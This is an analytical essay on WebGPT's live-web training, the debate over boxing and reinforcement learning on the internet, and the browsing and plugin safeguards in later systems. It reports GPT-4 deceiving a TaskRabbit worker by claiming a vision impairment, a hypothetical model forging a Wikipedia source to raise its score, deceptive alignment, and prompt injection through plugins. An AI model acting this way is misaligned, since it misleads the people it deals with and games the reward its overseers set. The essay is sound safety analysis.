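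The closest thing to exploitation that Nakano and colleagues observed was WebGPT choosing convincing references over representative ones. They saw early signs of this in its tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They also ran a small experiment with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, asking about each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming question was why the government faked it.

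The evidence of cherry-picking was weak. Questions that affirmed a false belief seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but the team thought the sample too small for a firm conclusion. It found no clear evidence that the wording affected whether an answer endorsed the belief, and every model's answers rejected such beliefs more often than they affirmed them.

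## The dispute over training a model on the live web, 2021 to 2022

Soon after OpenAI announced WebGPT in December 2021, people who followed AI risk asked whether the company had let GPT-3 out of the box. In the usual sense of boxing it had, because the model's queries and clicks now reached other people's servers. Some thought this was unsurprising, since a company building more capable AI was never likely to seal its models off. A more specific reply was that GET requests can have side effects. OpenAI relied on a browser that could only search and follow links, but on many websites the GET request sent by following a link does more than fetch a page. It can log a user out, delete a file or ban someone from a forum.

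### Links that delete things

People had learned this in May 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, a program they could install to speed up browsing. It fetched linked pages before anyone clicked on them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a warning from the makers of the online organiser Backpack, reported that some users' pages were disappearing.

An application might show a list of files with a "delete" link beside each one, where the address for the tenth file ends in "delete?id=10". When the owner opens the list, the accelerator requests every linked address, including that one. The request comes from the owner's logged-in browser, so the server accepts it and deletes the file. An "Are you sure?" box doesn't prevent this, because it is a script that runs when a person clicks the link, and the accelerator requests the address without clicking. One reader of the warning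 could no longer use webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. Another reported that a company database had lost important sales leads.

The mechanism is in some doubt. A few readers tested the accelerator and found that it fetched only links that a site had specially marked or that were under the user's cursor. Another suspected that Google was showing people saved copies of other users' pages, and that they then pressed "delete" themselves. But nobody disputed that many sites had links of this kind. In *A thought*, a mailing-list discussion from the same week, Henri Sivonen called them "objectively wrong" under the web standard and argued that Google was free to follow them. Another participant answered that the pattern was extremely common regardless of the standard.

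Developers had an excuse for letting GET requests change data. The standard of the time said that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that "SHOULD NOT" in internet standards allows exceptions for people who have weighed the consequences. Many developers thought a login page was reason enough, because search engine crawlers could not get past it. Willison, a web developer, at first agreed, but changed his mind when readers explained that a malicious page could make a logged-in visitor's browser send the same request. He later added that switching to POST does not stop that attack.

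In a passage quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, the HTTP standard does not hold the sender of a GET request accountable for side effects it did not ask for, such as the charge to an advertiser when someone opens an advertisement. This rule is useful for assigning blame in an argument between Google and a website, but less useful to an AI developer who wants to know whether a training run will damage anything.

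The objection is fairly weak for WebGPT itself. The model could not log in, so a server that required a login would have responded to a request to delete the tenth file with a login page. According to Signal v. Noise, it was hard to do damage on public pages, and a reader noted that search engines already follow links in much the same way. A search engine would probably have triggered a public link that deletes a record long before WebGPT reached it. Some such links would remain, since a site can ask search engines to skip certain addresses and a browsing model might open them anyway.

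A later model that browses while logged in to someone's account would no longer have the safeguard of being logged out, and a rule that permits only GET requests would not stop it from deleting a file.

Nakano and colleagues could have tested this directly, but their paper doesn't report such a test. Their software handled every request, so they could have searched its records for addresses containing words like "delete", "unsubscribe" or "logout" and checked what each one did.

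### Hilton's case against strict boxing

Jacob Hilton addressed the broader worry in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, which explained why he wanted to build language models that rarely say false things. One objection was that this work would let AI "out of the box" by encouraging research on models that act in the outside world, as WebGPT did. Hilton thought the concern was worth taking seriously but weakly supported.

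His main argument is that more capable models need less access to do harm. To put it in symbols, let c be a model's capability and a*(c) the lowest level of access at which its unintended behaviour could cause serious harm. As c rises, a*(c) falls. Holding a model to access level a protects people only while

a < a*(c)

For a weak model, a*(c) is so high that a browser makes no difference. Taking the browser away may also make no difference for an extremely capable model, because a*(c) may be so close to zero that even a conversation with its operators could be enough. Hilton concluded that only heavy restrictions on access would have a meaningful benefit, and that these would hinder research to an extent that is hard to justify.

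Oliver Habryka, who ran an online forum where much of the AI safety debate took place, could not follow this step when he discussed it in August 2022. He reasoned that if a little access will be enough for a capable model to do great harm, developers should restrict access a lot. To him, Hilton seemed to have drawn the opposite conclusion because the restriction was inconvenient. This criticism is a little unfair, since a precaution's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. But Hilton estimated neither, so a reader who puts a high value on the benefits has no reason to accept his conclusion.

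Habryka also thought that moderate restrictions help earlier than Hilton believed, because they make it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people. If that is right, access affects capability, so the two can't be treated as independent. But GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of web text, so it is unclear how much a read-only browser would have added.

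There is a period when a model could do serious damage with web access but could not break out of a closed test system. Hilton acknowledged the argument that a habit of open access, once established, would be most dangerous in that period, but he did not find it persuasive and invited a better version. The argument is stronger the longer the period lasts, because a norm against live web access could prevent a lot of harm over several years but would achieve little over a few months. Developers can measure the length of the period by testing what each new model could do with a browser and whether it can escape from a closed system. Neither kind of result existed for GPT-3's successors when Hilton was writing.

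His other argument was that early work reveals risks while the stakes are still low. He favoured careful risk assessment before each project, along with monitoring, and expected organisations to get better at both with practice. In the comments under his post, he added that catching misalignment early is worth less if capabilities are going to jump suddenly. He meant misalignment such as deliberately deceiving people to win their approval, and he saw no clear signs of this in the language models of the time.

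One commenter who expected a sudden jump thought the condition was less important than Hilton did. The commenter argued that gradual progress doesn't guarantee that the lessons carry over, because methods that keep a small child honest may stop working when the child grows up. And a sudden jump might still leave the leading project a few months to use what it had learned. The value of early work therefore depends on whether the methods keep working in more capable models, and researchers can only partly check this in advance.

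### Where the bright line runs

Hilton proposed thinking carefully before training models on tasks that "actually require real-world side effects". He hoped to see, within a few years, an assistant that could do any reasonable task through text-based interfaces, provided that the task did not require such effects. For example, it could compare flight prices but not book a flight.

The line is easy to apply, since a developer only has to look at the task. But a model can cause side effects while doing a task that requires none. A model asked only to explain magnets is on the permitted side of the line, yet if its browser can submit forms, it has everything it needs to forge a Wikipedia source. To rule that out, a developer needs a second line, between commands that can change something on a server and commands that can't. WebGPT kept to both lines, but *Truthful LMs* states only the one about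 tasks. A company could therefore respect Hilton's line and still create the danger that he and his co-authors had described a few weeks earlier.

A developer who trains a model to act on websites, rather than only read them, also changes what the training rewards. If the task is to book a flight, the developer rewards the model for completing the booking, and so deliberately makes it better at causing side effects. Unwanted side effects are then harder to spot, because the reviewer has to separate them from the changes the user asked for.

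### "Reinforcement learning on the internet"

The longest argument over WebGPT was in August 2022, between Habryka and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Christiano had already taken a side, telling members of the WebGPT team that the case for significant risk seemed very weak, and Hilton thanked him for feedback on *Truthful LMs*. Christiano believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if someone had made a convincing case against it. He also feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases where there were good arguments against them.

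Habryka described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and considered this about the worst direction AI research could take in terms of immediate risk. He did not think connecting GPT-3 was dangerous, but he objected to where the work was heading. Training a model to browse rewards agency, meaning choosing a series of actions to pursue a goal, and many actions on the live web have permanent side effects that are hard for people to supervise. Habryka expected such training to make models more strategic and to increase the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other aim.

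The description fits OpenAI's RL experiments better than its main system, which didn't use RL because RL added so little. WebGPT is poor evidence that live browsing strongly rewards agency. That doesn't resolve Habryka's worry about direction, since another developer could use much more RL on a more capable model.

He was partly right about supervision. The contractors who compared answers saw the text and the saved passages, neither of which would have shown an effect on a stranger's website. But a session contained at most 100 short commands, which a reviewer could have read in a few minutes. The reviewer still could not have seen how the servers processed those commands. A browser with more commands would make the record longer and the consequences harder to guess.

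### What the training rewarded

Christiano answered that OpenAI had not trained WebGPT on obscure long-term consequences across the internet. It had trained the model on people's evaluations of answers. This matters because of how RL changes behaviour. Leaving out details, the pressure on an action is proportional to

E[score | the model takes the action] − E[score]

where E means the average over many attempts at the same question. If attempts that include the action score better than average, training makes the action more common.

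A harmful click that does not affect the answer leaves this difference at zero, so training does not reinforce it. The same is true of a scheme that would bring benefits a year later, because the score is fixed at the end of the session. Christiano's reply is therefore a good answer to the fear that WebGPT's training would directly reward long-range plans. It applies less to plans that a model might form for other reasons, the kind Habryka had in mind when he mentioned deception.

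Christiano's point about the reward also doesn't cover the forged Wikipedia source. The model makes the edit, quotes it and receives its score in the same session, so the edit raises the score and training makes the action more common. In this example, the protection came from the read-only browser.

Permanent changes complicate the calculation further. If one session plants a false sentence and a hundred later sessions find and quote it, training rewards the later sessions for choosing a convincing page but gives the first session no credit for their success. The model could then learn to depend on polluted pages without learning to pollute them. Nobody reading the scores would notice a problem, because each later session's score would look deserved.

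Researchers could have tested Habryka's prediction about agency without the live web. They could have trained one copy of a model to browse by imitation and another by RL, placed both in a simulated web with edit forms, stored passwords and other people's accounts, and counted how often each copy used them when the task did not call for it. A large gap would support the prediction. If there were no gap, researchers would need to repeat the test with a more capable model before taking much reassurance from the result. Nakano and colleagues did not run a comparison like this.

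### Weaker models with more access

Christiano's broader reply was that keeping models off the internet is a poor tradeoff. He thought the main dangers came from intelligence, so he wanted less intelligent models that do more useful things. Removing the browser, he argued, makes a model only slightly safer but much less useful. To make up for that, the developer has to build a smarter model, which leaves more risk than before.

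This can be stated more exactly. Let usefulness U and risk R both depend on capability c and access a. Christiano's position amounts to

(∂R/∂c) / (∂U/∂c) > (∂R/∂a) / (∂U/∂a)

The inequality means that making a model more useful by increasing its capability adds more risk than making it equally useful by giving it more access. A small model that looks up the date of an eruption can be as useful as a much larger one that has memorised it, and is probably less dangerous. The inequality is less obviously true for a model that can find flaws in software, because each additional kind of access may make such a model much more dangerous.

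He also objected to boxing itself. He argued that an AI that is dangerous with internet access is very likely dangerous without it, and that a single leak would be catastrophic for a laboratory that relies on boxing. He thought developers should instead build an AI that would not harm them even if it had the means and they were not watching. He accepted that several layers of protection are better than one, but thought a rule limiting AIs to harmless tools would distract people from the larger problem.

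The bargain makes sense if developers want a fixed amount of usefulness and choose the safest way to get it, but competing companies usually want as much as they can get. If browsing makes a model more valuable, a company has more money and more reason to train a smarter one, which adds to the risk from browsing itself. Habryka argued similarly that WebGPT would increase the economic returns from AI and so bring dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought that most of the acceleration came from products and from building larger models, and that a world full of powerful but unused AI would not last long anyway.

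Later events favour Habryka on this one point. Developers have since both given their models live web access and made them far more capable, so web access did not replace greater capability. That does not show that withholding browsers would have been safer, because the companies might have built the more capable models anyway.

Another participant in the discussion questioned whether intelligence can be measured on one scale. A model might be brilliant at chemistry and ignorant of how its own laboratory works, and limiting its access would be a way to keep it ignorant. This is a reasonable goal for a system that learns from selected documents, but it was already impossible for one like GPT-3, which had learned from text on nearly every subject.

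### Live training or live use

Some of the disagreement was about when a model would be kept offline. Habryka believed that the leading laboratories planned to keep imperfectly aligned models contained while using them for alignment research. As evidence, he quoted an OpenAI statement that models doing such research "don't need unrestricted access to the internet". Another participant read this as a plan to keep the model offline during training and connect it afterwards.

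Habryka replied that much of his objection to WebGPT was to training on the live internet. He expected things to go wrong during training, so he saw little sense in giving a model access then and removing it later. Keeping models offline during training is a much narrower demand than a ban on browsing. A developer could train a model on an offline copy of the web, connect it to the live web on release, and keep most of the usefulness that Christiano wanted to protect. Training this way would take extra engineering, and the pages would be out of date.

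OpenAI had itself described web access as a new risk "at train time", so the two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagreed about whether the risk was large enough to justify avoiding it. Training became important again in 2026, when an OpenAI model accidentally attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, Willison (2026) suspected that the key factor was that the model was still in training.

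### How large a share of the risk

Christiano said he would think differently if WebGPT accounted for a meaningful share of the risk from OpenAI's activities, for example more than 0.1%. The figure surprised Habryka, who estimated that the project used 4% or 5% of OpenAI's research staff. He thought 1% of the risk would be a more reasonable starting point, even for someone who did not consider the work especially dangerous.

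Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differed tenfold, but they were measuring different things. Christiano meant direct risk, most of which he attributed to training smarter models and to releasing AI that the public might use in unexpected ways. Habryka also counted indirect effects, such as getting better at RL in general. When Christiano considered indirect effects broadly, including the possibility that OpenAI's success was dangerous, he said his estimate would move back towards the project's share of the company's activities. On that definition, the two estimates are fairly close. Neither estimate is based on data about harm. A project's share of the staff is also a poor guide to its share of the danger, because a small team can do something unusually risky.

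### Warnings that teach cheaply

Christiano thought that examples of reward hacking in a successor to WebGPT would reduce risk considerably by showing people the problem, while doing almost no direct harm. This is Hilton's early-warning argument applied to a specific kind of failure.

Hacking can serve as an early warning only if it appears in models too weak to do much damage, and if someone notices it and builds the next model differently as a result. WebGPT's browser made such hacking unlikely to appear because it prevented the model from editing pages. The experiment could reveal only milder habits, such as cherry-picking sources. Researchers would have learned more from a browser that let the model submit forms, but they would have put the people running the websites at risk.

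A tripwire test on a private copy of Wikipedia avoids that choice. The early-warning argument is a good reason to study reward hacking, but only a weak reason to study it on the live web. The live web does contain surprises that no designer would think to put in a simulation, but a short, closely watched trial would be enough to study them without connecting an entire training run.

Habryka agreed that finding risky behaviour early was generally sensible. But he wanted strong safeguards around such work and a clear message that researchers should soon stop doing it, which he did not think WebGPT had conveyed. The paper conveyed part of this message by calling for a rising burden of proof, but it did not specify a point at which the work should stop.

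Christiano's expectation would have proved correct if developers had seen reward hacking in early browsing models and then changed how they trained later ones. Reward hacking is now easy to find, but METR's 2025 test suggests that no one had removed it by then, despite plenty of examples.

### Who decides, and who follows

Some critics were harsher than Habryka. One wrote that keeping an AI off the internet was the most basic precaution, and that OpenAI had abandoned it in a way it knew could be exploited. A reader who shared the concern about training advanced AI online thought this criticism was unfair, because OpenAI had considered where to draw the line and explained why it believed WebGPT was on the safe side. The reader argued that without some such line, people would have to unplug their computers before running any program.

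The same reader raised a more troubling possibility. If several teams consider a dangerous project, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Suppose that each of ten teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them proceeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65%, although each team is right nine times out of ten. Real teams read each other's work and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent, and a mistake may be caught or may spread. The calculation still bears on WebGPT's rising burden of proof, because a standard that each company applies to itself will be met first by the company that applies it most loosely. Informal advice of the kind Christiano gave can correct a team's mistakes, but it doesn't have the same effect as an outside reviewer who can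 stop the project.

Habryka expected WebGPT's main effect to be on other developers, and mentioned the startup Adept as already moving in a similar direction. One participant thought this overstated OpenAI's influence, because six months earlier Meta's researchers had published a chatbot that used a search engine. Others replied that the chatbot only received documents from its searches, whereas WebGPT chose which links to follow.

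Christiano thought the best argument against the project was that WebGPT was an appealing use of AI, so publishing it might draw more people into the area. He could imagine that effect being large enough to make publication harmful on balance, but he did not believe it was.

Hilton hoped that early projects would set good examples. OpenAI had published its list of commands and its reasons for leaving out forms, so other teams could copy the restrictions along with the browser. Habryka feared that they would copy the browser and then add forms and logins.

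## How other research systems limited web access, 2021 to 2022

Most systems that other teams built around the same time as WebGPT gave the model less access to the web, but one from the startup Adept gave it much more.

### Searching without clicking

Meta's researchers connected a chatbot to a search engine in July 2021, before OpenAI announced WebGPT. Their system, described in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), uses two models. One reads the conversation and writes a search query. Software sends the query to Bing and collects the text of five results, and the other model uses that text to write a reply. Neither model can click on a link or request another page. Both learned by imitation, from 8,614 conversations in which one crowdworker could look things up while chatting with another.

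In most of the experiments, the software read pages from a November 2020 snapshot of the web. Bing returned a list of addresses, and the software looked up each one in the snapshot. Microsoft received the queries, but the software did not contact the websites. The team switched to live Bing search for the human evaluation. People marked 5.3% of the system's replies as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for a version that could not search.

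Google's chatbot LaMDA had a slightly wider set of tools: a search system, a calculator and a translator, each of which took a line of text and returned lines of text (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). The search system returned short facts and extracts from web pages. LaMDA could not open the pages, but it could search again. In one example, about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model sent the same query twice, and the second search returned the second-ranked result, which had more detail.

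DeepMind's GopherCite did not control its own web searches. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), software forwarded the user's question to Google, downloaded up to ten pages and put their text in the prompt. The model then wrote an answer with a supporting quotation, which the software could force to match the page word for word. The model therefore could not easily invent a quotation, and it had no way to change the page. In one set of instructions, the team told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and it used such ratings to train the reward model for RL. If GopherCite had been able to edit web pages, it would have had the same incentive to forge sources that worried the WebGPT team.

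Six months later DeepMind let a model write its own Google queries. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RL. In its transcripts, search queries and replies have different speaker labels. In one version, the model searches when

log p("Search Query" | conversation) > log p("Agent" | conversation)

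or in other words, when it rates a query as the more likely next entry. The team also wrote 23 rules for Sparrow and trained it to break them less often. Some concern false statements, such as a claim to have taken an action in the real world. Sparrow could do little there except search, so a false claim of action was a more realistic problem than a harmful action.

### A shop that sells nothing

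*WebShop* (2022) introduced a simulated online store for training and testing agents, with 1.18 million real products and descriptions taken from Amazon. An agent might receive an instruction to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. It searches, picks a product and its options, and presses "buy". This places no real order, and software scores the purchase by comparing the product with the instruction.

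Hilton's bright line would rule out buying something on a real site. WebShop is a simulated shop, so developers can train agents to buy things there without placing real orders. One agent imitated 1,012 human sessions and then practised with RL on 10,587 more instructions. In 500 tests, it found a product that met every requirement 28.7% of the time. At that rate, a real shop could have received more than 350 wrong orders from the tests alone, and many more during practice.

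### ReAct's ethics statement

The clearest safety argument among these systems comes from researchers at Princeton and Google. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a model to alternate between reasoning in writing and taking actions. If A is the set of actions the model can take and L is everything it can write as reasoning, its full set of options is

Â = A ∪ L

In ReAct, the model can write thoughts as well as take actions. Thoughts change nothing outside the model, so they can be unlimited while the set of actions stays tiny. On Wikipedia, the model had three actions. It could search for an article and receive its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. In WebShop, it could search, choose a product, choose options and buy.

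In their ethics statement, Yao and colleagues write that a language model connected to an outside environment, such as the web, might look up inappropriate or private information or take harmful actions. They limited their model to Wikipedia and WebShop, which they considered free of private information, and left dangerous actions out of the design. For example, the model cannot edit Wikipedia or make real purchases in WebShop. They also ask researchers to be aware of these risks before designing more extensive experiments.

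The privacy argument is reasonable, though slightly imprecise. Wikipedia has many biographies of living people, but the facts in them are already public, and a model limited to an encyclopedia and a product catalogue cannot search elsewhere for a stranger's home address.

The model used the real Wikipedia but could not edit it, because its commands were read-only and would remain so on any encyclopedia. In WebShop the model did have a "buy" command, and purchases were harmless only because the shop was fake. If someone connected the same model and prompt to a real shop, it would spend money.

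The statement does not discuss training, during which the WebGPT team had expected a harmful habit to grow. This omission hardly matters for the main experiments, because the model's weights stayed fixed and it learned the task from a few examples in its prompt. But Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models on 3,000 Wikipedia sessions that had ended in correct answers. Selecting successful sessions works somewhat like reinforcement learning, since the trained model picks up whatever habits those sessions shared. There was little to exploit in this case, because the commands were read-only and the team judged answers against a fixed key. Even a forged source would not have made a wrong answer count as correct.

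Thoughts made the model better at using the access it had. With the same actions available in WebShop, they raised its success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. This is modest evidence for the WebGPT team's view that the same restrictions become less reassuring as models improve.

### ACT-1 in a real browser

Adept's *ACT-1* (September 2022) describes a model that used an ordinary browser through a Chrome extension, which let it see a page, click, type and scroll. Its possible actions depended on the buttons, boxes and menus on each page. Nobody could list them all in a table, as OpenAI could with WebGPT's ten commands, because each website's designers determined what a click would do.

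Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes a demonstration in which Adept's model searched the property site Redfin for a Houston house for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. Other demonstrations used Google Sheets, Craigslist and Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Adept said that one sentence could replace ten or more clicks in Salesforce, which probably means the model was working inside someone's account with that person's permissions.

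Adept acknowledged that such systems could cause harm "if misused or misaligned with user preferences". It planned to rely on human feedback, machine-learning techniques against misuse, and a careful, staged release. It also said the model could correct a mistake after one piece of feedback, but this is less reassuring if the mistake has already changed a customer's record. Adept did not say how ACT-1 was trained or whether it had practised on live sites. The project fits Habryka's prediction about forms and logins, but the announcement does not mention WebGPT and is not evidence that OpenAI inspired the project.

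### The systems compared

| System | What the model could do | Live or stored pages | Training or use only | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot, by Komeili and colleagues | Write a search query | Stored in most experiments, live in the human evaluation | Both, with training by imitation | Toxic, biased or false pages |
| LaMDA, by Thoppilan and colleagues | Send text to search, a calculator and a translator | Extracts from the open web | Both, with training by imitation | None from web queries in the main text |
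| GopherCite, by Menick and colleagues | Nothing; software forwarded the question | Pages found by Google; paper does not say if live during RL | Both, including RL | Unreliable sources, cherry-picked quotations |
| Sparrow, by Glaese and colleagues | Write a search query | Google results | Both, including RL | Harmful or false statements, covered by its rules |
| ReAct on Wikipedia, by Yao and colleagues | Search, find a phrase, answer | Wikipedia through a web interface | Mostly use; smaller models trained on successful sessions | Private or inappropriate lookups, harmful actions |
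| ReAct in WebShop, by Yao and colleagues | Search, choose, buy | Simulated shop | Use only; other agents trained there | The same as on Wikipedia |
| ACT-1, by Adept | Click, type and scroll | Live websites | Use shown; training not described | Misuse, misalignment with users' preferences |

### Pages that nobody has checked

Several of the dangers in the table concern how the web might affect a model's answers, rather than how the model might affect the web. In an article about models that search, the technology news site VentureBeat explained that developers usually filter the text they train on, but a live page gets no such check before the model reads it. EleutherAI, a research group, for example, left out material it considered unacceptably biased when it built a public training set.

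Search engines do some of the filtering for these systems, but they also influence the answers. VentureBeat described a DeepMind system that reads the first 20 pages Google returns, selects 50 paragraphs and writes four answers from each. A page ranked 21st cannot affect any of the 200 candidate answers, however good it is. Google's ranking favours sites with features such as encryption and mobile support, which have little to do with accuracy, and site owners can game it. Komeili and colleagues viewed this reliance on search engines more favourably, because a model can benefit from decades of work on reducing harmful results. Both views are plausible, since a search company can remove many bad results and still have too much influence over what a model tells people.

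Menick and colleagues thought that limiting a system to a list of trusted sites would not be enough, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim. In their test on short factual questions, raters found the best system's answers plausible and well supported 80% of the time when it used pages from Google and 75% when it used only Wikipedia. The gap is within the margin of error, and the test favoured Wikipedia because the dataset's own supporting passages came from there.

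GopherCite would have made its most interesting mistakes even with better sources. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The page was accurate, but the model treated fiction as fact. On TruthfulQA, which the WebGPT team had also used, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative.

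A model with no network connection can still repeat a falsehood from a stored page, so taking away its commands does not prevent this kind of harm. Even a perfect list of sources does not make a "delete" link safe to follow. As models become more capable, they should get better at telling satire from fact, but their actions become more dangerous. Both concerns apply to the forged Wikipedia source, because the model itself would write the unreliable page.

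### Why the teams chose these limits

Yao and colleagues said they excluded edits and real purchases for safety. They designed the rest of the Wikipedia interface for a research purpose, deliberately making its search commands weaker than the best retrieval tools so that the model would have to reason about what to look up.

The stated reasons for limiting web access in other systems were mostly practical. Komeili and colleagues used stored pages so that they could compare live search engines fairly with methods that search a fixed database. Thoppilan and colleagues capped the number of queries to prevent an endless loop, and set the cap at four in the Gascoigne example. Menick and colleagues kept Reddit out of some searches so that GopherCite would not find the human answers it was competing against. They used the user's question unchanged as the search query because they wanted to study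 reading comprehension, and called the richer searching in WebGPT and LaMDA an "exciting, complementary direction". *WebShop* presents its simulated store as a way to get realistic language and automatic scoring at scale.

These choices also reduced what the models could do to other people's websites, but a team that adopts a limit for convenience can drop it for the same reason. Meta's researchers moved from stored pages to live search within a single paper, and within six months DeepMind stopped forwarding questions and let the model write queries. Neither step was very risky with the models of 2022. But a developer that never thought of a limit as a safety measure is unlikely to apply the WebGPT team's rising burden of proof when removing it.

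## Browsing and plugins reach ChatGPT users in 2023

Live web access became a consumer product in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine. To answer a question, the software searched Bing, and the model wrote a response with links to the pages it had used. WebGPT had also relied on Bing, but the new chatbot used GPT-4, a much more capable successor to GPT-3, as Lazzaro (2023) noted in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose*. ChatGPT itself had no browser yet, and its training text ended in September 2021. When OpenAI announced a browser for it in March, CMSWire (2023) pointed out that the company's models already had a web connection through Bing.

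OpenAI's original safety case relied on WebGPT's limited browser and on the judgement that GPT-3 was too weak to get around the limits. OpenAI could give GPT-4 the same browser, but it could not assume the same weakness in GPT-4.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model in March 2023, describes tests of what GPT-4 could do when connected to other software. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, which tested whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. ARC's researchers ran GPT-4 in a loop in which the model wrote its reasoning and some code, and software ran the code and returned the result. The model could also pass parts of the job to copies of itself.

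In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should make up an excuse. It claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model needed a way to send messages, which a read-only browser doesn't provide, but it didn't need to hack anything.

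ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC had not trained the model for these tasks or tested the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

In a separate test, a red teamer (someone who deliberately looks for ways a system can cause harm) gave GPT-4 five tools: a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a check on whether a compound is for sale, and a chemical synthesis planner. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found alternative compounds that a person could buy. The red teamer ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same steps to find substitutes for dangerous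 compounds. Each tool is fairly ordinary, so a reviewer who assessed them separately might have approved all five.

Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. This suggests that GPT-4 was unlikely to break out of a well-built browser, although OpenAI did not report testing this directly. The finding is better evidence than Nakano and colleagues had offered about GPT-3.

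### The browser's safeguards

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI published *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which introduced a web browser and a code interpreter that OpenAI ran itself, along with 12 plugins from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI named WebGPT and GopherCite among the projects that had motivated the browser. The announcement's contributors include Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, two of the four people who led WebGPT, so at least some of those involved knew the earlier arguments.

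ChatGPT's browser could send only GET requests. OpenAI wrote that this limit ruled out "transactional" operations such as submitting forms, and that it "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks". The rule was a little looser than WebGPT's, which allowed only searches and existing links, because a GET request can go to any address, including one that a user or a model has just written. OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT could compose its own addresses.

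The browser also ran as a service isolated from the rest of OpenAI's systems. If a hostile page exploited a flaw in the software that processed it, the attacker would reach a machine with little else on it. This improved on the approach of Nakano and colleagues, who had dealt with privilege escalation mainly by pointing to the weakness of their model. The isolation protected OpenAI's infrastructure, but not websites whose links had side effects.

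Some of the other measures did help websites. The browser obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should not open. It identified itself as "ChatGPT-User", so an owner could block it without blocking Google. When a site blocked it, the user might see a "click failed" message. These measures partly address a gap in the case for WebGPT, which might have opened links that site owners had asked search engines to skip.

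OpenAI published the network addresses its browser used, which helped site owners recognise it, and capped how fast it could send requests. Even harmless GET requests could overload a small site when a very large number of people used the browser and many asked about the same news story, though a cap hardly matters for a single experimental model.

OpenAI relied on Microsoft's work on ranking reliable sources, and on Bing's "safe-mode" filter for problematic material, to maintain the quality of what the model read. ChatGPT also showed users which sites it had visited and cited them in its answers.

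### Code without a network, and plugins that could act

The code interpreter let ChatGPT write and run Python programs. Users could upload files and download the results, but OpenAI blocked the programs from accessing the internet. It explained that AI-generated code should not have "unintended side-effects in the real world", and accepted that the block made the tool less useful.

OpenAI let the model act through third-party plugins. For each plugin, a developer wrote a short description of the service for the model and a list of the requests the service would accept. When a user enabled the plugin, software put this text in the prompt. The model then decided when to call the service and what to send. According to TechCrunch, the Instacart plugin could order from local stores, and Zapier's could trigger tasks in Gmail, Google Sheets and other apps.

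Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to find a pancake recipe online and order the ingredients. One tool reads the recipe with a GET request and changes nothing. The recipe contains a typing error and calls for 40 eggs instead of 4. The model copies the number into an order, and the grocery plugin places it. The reading tool was read-only throughout, but what it read determined what the other tool bought. If B is the set of things the browser can do and P the set of things the plugins can do, the whole system can do everything in

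B ∪ P

and it is read-only only if everything in P is read-only too. Someone who had planted hidden instructions in the recipe could have used the same route on purpose.

In 2023 OpenAI made this combination harder, perhaps unintentionally. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe browsing, the code interpreter and third-party plugins as three separate experimental models, and users chose one from a menu. OpenAI did not present the separation as a safeguard, and outside developers could still offer plugins that read web pages.

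Before the launch, red teamers inside and outside OpenAI found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse information that ChatGPT sent them. OpenAI said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, make plugins' activity more visible to users, and justify a gradual release. It gave no figures, including on how often the same attacks worked once the safeguards were in place.

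### What remained of the WebGPT argument

The safety discussion in the announcement is longer than the three paragraphs in the WebGPT paper, but it covers different ground.

| Subject | WebGPT paper, December 2021 | Plugin announcement, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | None | None in the browser |
| Requests | Bing searches and existing links | Bing searches and GET requests |
| Remaining risk | "Very low" for exploiting side effects | Reduced but not eliminated |
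| Breaking out of the browser | Model too weak | Isolated service |
| Live access during training | A risk in its own right | No mention |
| Standard of proof | Should rise with capability | No mention; gradual release |
| Early detection | Tripwire tests | Red teaming |
| Users | A general mention of risk | Fraud, spam, mistaken actions, misused data |
| Publishers | No mention | robots.txt, a named visitor, rate limits, citations |
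| Outside developers | None involved | Could connect their own services |

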